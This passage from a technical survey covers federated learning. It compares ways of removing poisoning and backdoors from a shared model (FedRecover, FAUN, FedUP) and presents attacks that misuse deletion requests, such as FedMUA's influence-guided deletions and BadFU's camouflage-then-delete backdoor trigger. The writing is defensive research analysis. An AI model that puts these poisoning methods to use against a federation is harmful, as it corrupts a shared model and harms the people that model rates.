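Filtering before a round takes the least computation. FAVD, for example, added about 9% to the running time. But filtering only prevents further harm, and the global model keeps what it has already learned from the bad data.

Further training may remove some of that, as it did in Tolpegin and colleagues' experiments after the label-flipping clients left. Li and colleagues found that continuing to train on the remaining data removed their backdoors about as well as retraining from scratch, with much less computation. This worked because Δ-Influence had found enough of the poison. When Goel and colleagues continued training with much of the poison still in the data, the backdoor survived.

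Retraining from scratch removes everything the model learned from the deleted data, but every remaining client has to repeat all its work.

Federated unlearning tries to get a similar result with less work. *FedRecover* (2022) replays the training without the flagged clients, using a record of every global model and every client's update. The server can't simply reuse the old updates, because the replayed model soon differs from the original one. It therefore estimates what client $i$ would have sent in round $t$:

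$$\hat g_t^i = \bar g_t^i + \tilde H_t^i\,(\hat w_t - \bar w_t)$$

Here $\bar g_t^i$ is the client's original gradient, $\bar w_t$ and $\hat w_t$ are the original and replayed models, and $\tilde H_t^i$ approximates the client's Hessian. For example, client A, with data {1, 1}, has a gradient of 1 when the global estimate is 2. If the replayed estimate is 1.5, the formula gives 1 + 1 × (1.5 − 2) = 0.5, which is the client's exact gradient at 1.5.

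Errors build up in larger models, so the server collects real updates from clients in the first 20 rounds, every tenth round after that, and the last five. Over 2,000 rounds, each client takes part in about 220, which saves roughly 89% of its work. The recovered models were about as accurate as retrained ones. This was usually true even when the list of malicious clients contained mistakes, but the retrained models used the same faulty list, so the result doesn't show that a recovered model is clean when the server has missed an attacker.

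In *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a faster method, FAUN. The server averages each malicious client's last ten updates, adjusts the average to be as harmful as possible on a small clean dataset, and subtracts it from the global model. It does this for ten rounds while the honest clients keep training. The honest clients then train for 40 more rounds.

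The table shows results on MNIST with six malicious clients out of 20. FedEraser and Crab also use stored updates to speed up retraining. The last column shows results for a separate model-poisoning attack meant to lower overall accuracy.

| Method | Time, backdoor | Backdoor success | Accuracy, backdoor | Accuracy, untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 99.8% | 97.8% | 70.4% |
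| Retraining | 406 s | 0.3% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| FedRecover | 744 s | 0.5% | 90.4% | 92.7% |
| FedEraser | 490 s | 1.1% | 91.8% | 95.3% |
| Crab | 338 s | 0.8% | 93.7% | 93.6% |
| FAUN | 124 s | 0.5% | 97.3% | 96.3% |

FedRecover and FedEraser took longer than retraining and gave less accurate models. This doesn't contradict FedRecover's own figures, which measure the work saved by clients. FedRecover moves that work to the server, which makes sense when the clients are phones but may not when they are hospitals with good computers.

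FAUN was the fastest, mainly because it ran for 50 rounds instead of 200. Retraining took about two seconds per round, and at that speed 50 ordinary rounds would account for about 100 of FAUN's 124 seconds. The comparison omits the simplest alternative, dropping the malicious clients and continuing ordinary training for 50 rounds, so it is unclear how much of the recovery comes from FAUN's subtraction.

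These methods don't need help from the malicious clients, who can't be counted on to give it, as Romandini, Borcea and colleagues (2025) point out in *FedUP*. But the server must store individual updates, which rules out ordinary secure aggregation and puts private data at risk if someone breaks into the server. FedUP stores only one round of updates. It compares the last updates from malicious and honest clients, finds large parameters on which they differ most, and sets these to zero. A few more rounds of training then repair the model. Romandini and colleagues report that FedUP matched retraining at removing label flipping and backdoors, provided most clients were honest.

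All of these methods remove whole clients. Removing 30 scans from a hospital's contribution still requires the hospital's cooperation. The influence-based correction that Mahdavi and colleagues tested left most of a backdoor in place. For scattered mistakes, it is usually more practical to fix the labels and continue training, or to retrain if the errors have seriously damaged the model.

### Attacks that use deletion requests

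A system for removing data also gives attackers something new to exploit. Romandini and colleagues warn that attackers could trigger unlearning repeatedly to keep training from converging, and FedUP limits how often unlearning can run.

*FedMUA* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a more precise attack. Privacy laws such as Europe's GDPR give people the right to have their data erased, so a federation may have to accept deletion requests from its clients. In the paper's example, several banks train a credit-rating model together, and one bank wants the model to give a rival's customer a low rating. That bank uses influence functions to find which of its own records most help the model rate the customer correctly. It then sends deletion requests based on altered versions of those records, which cause more of what the model learned to be removed than should be.

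The main tests used 10 or 20 clients, depending on the unlearning method. Two were malicious, and their requests covered 0.3% of the data. The table shows how often the model misclassified the chosen target, averaged over two unlearning methods and four aggregation rules.

| Dataset | IID | Non-IID |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 91% | 70% |
| MNIST | 84% | 49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93% | 84% |

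Overall accuracy hardly changed, so ordinary monitoring would miss the attack. Krum, the trimmed mean and the median gave little protection. On real credit records, the attack succeeded 55% of the time. It depended on the influence scores, since choosing the records at random worked far less often, and almost never on MNIST. The attack also succeeded less often as Chen and colleagues added honest clients, which is consistent with dilution.

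Their defence relies on the malicious clients' updates being unusually large in the first rounds of unlearning. The server finds these updates with a standard outlier test and multiplies them by 0.1. This reduced the attack's success rate to 35% on Purchase, 15% on MNIST and 58% on CIFAR-10. An attacker who knew about the test could probably send smaller updates, and the server might also shrink a legitimate request from an unusual client.

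The server could instead accept deletion requests only for data that the client had committed to before training. That should block altered records, but not the attack in *BadFU* (2025), where every example the client asks to delete was in its training data. The client trains on backdoor examples and on camouflage examples that keep the backdoor inactive, then asks for the camouflage to be deleted, which activates the backdoor. A filter that happened to delete the camouflage could also activate it.
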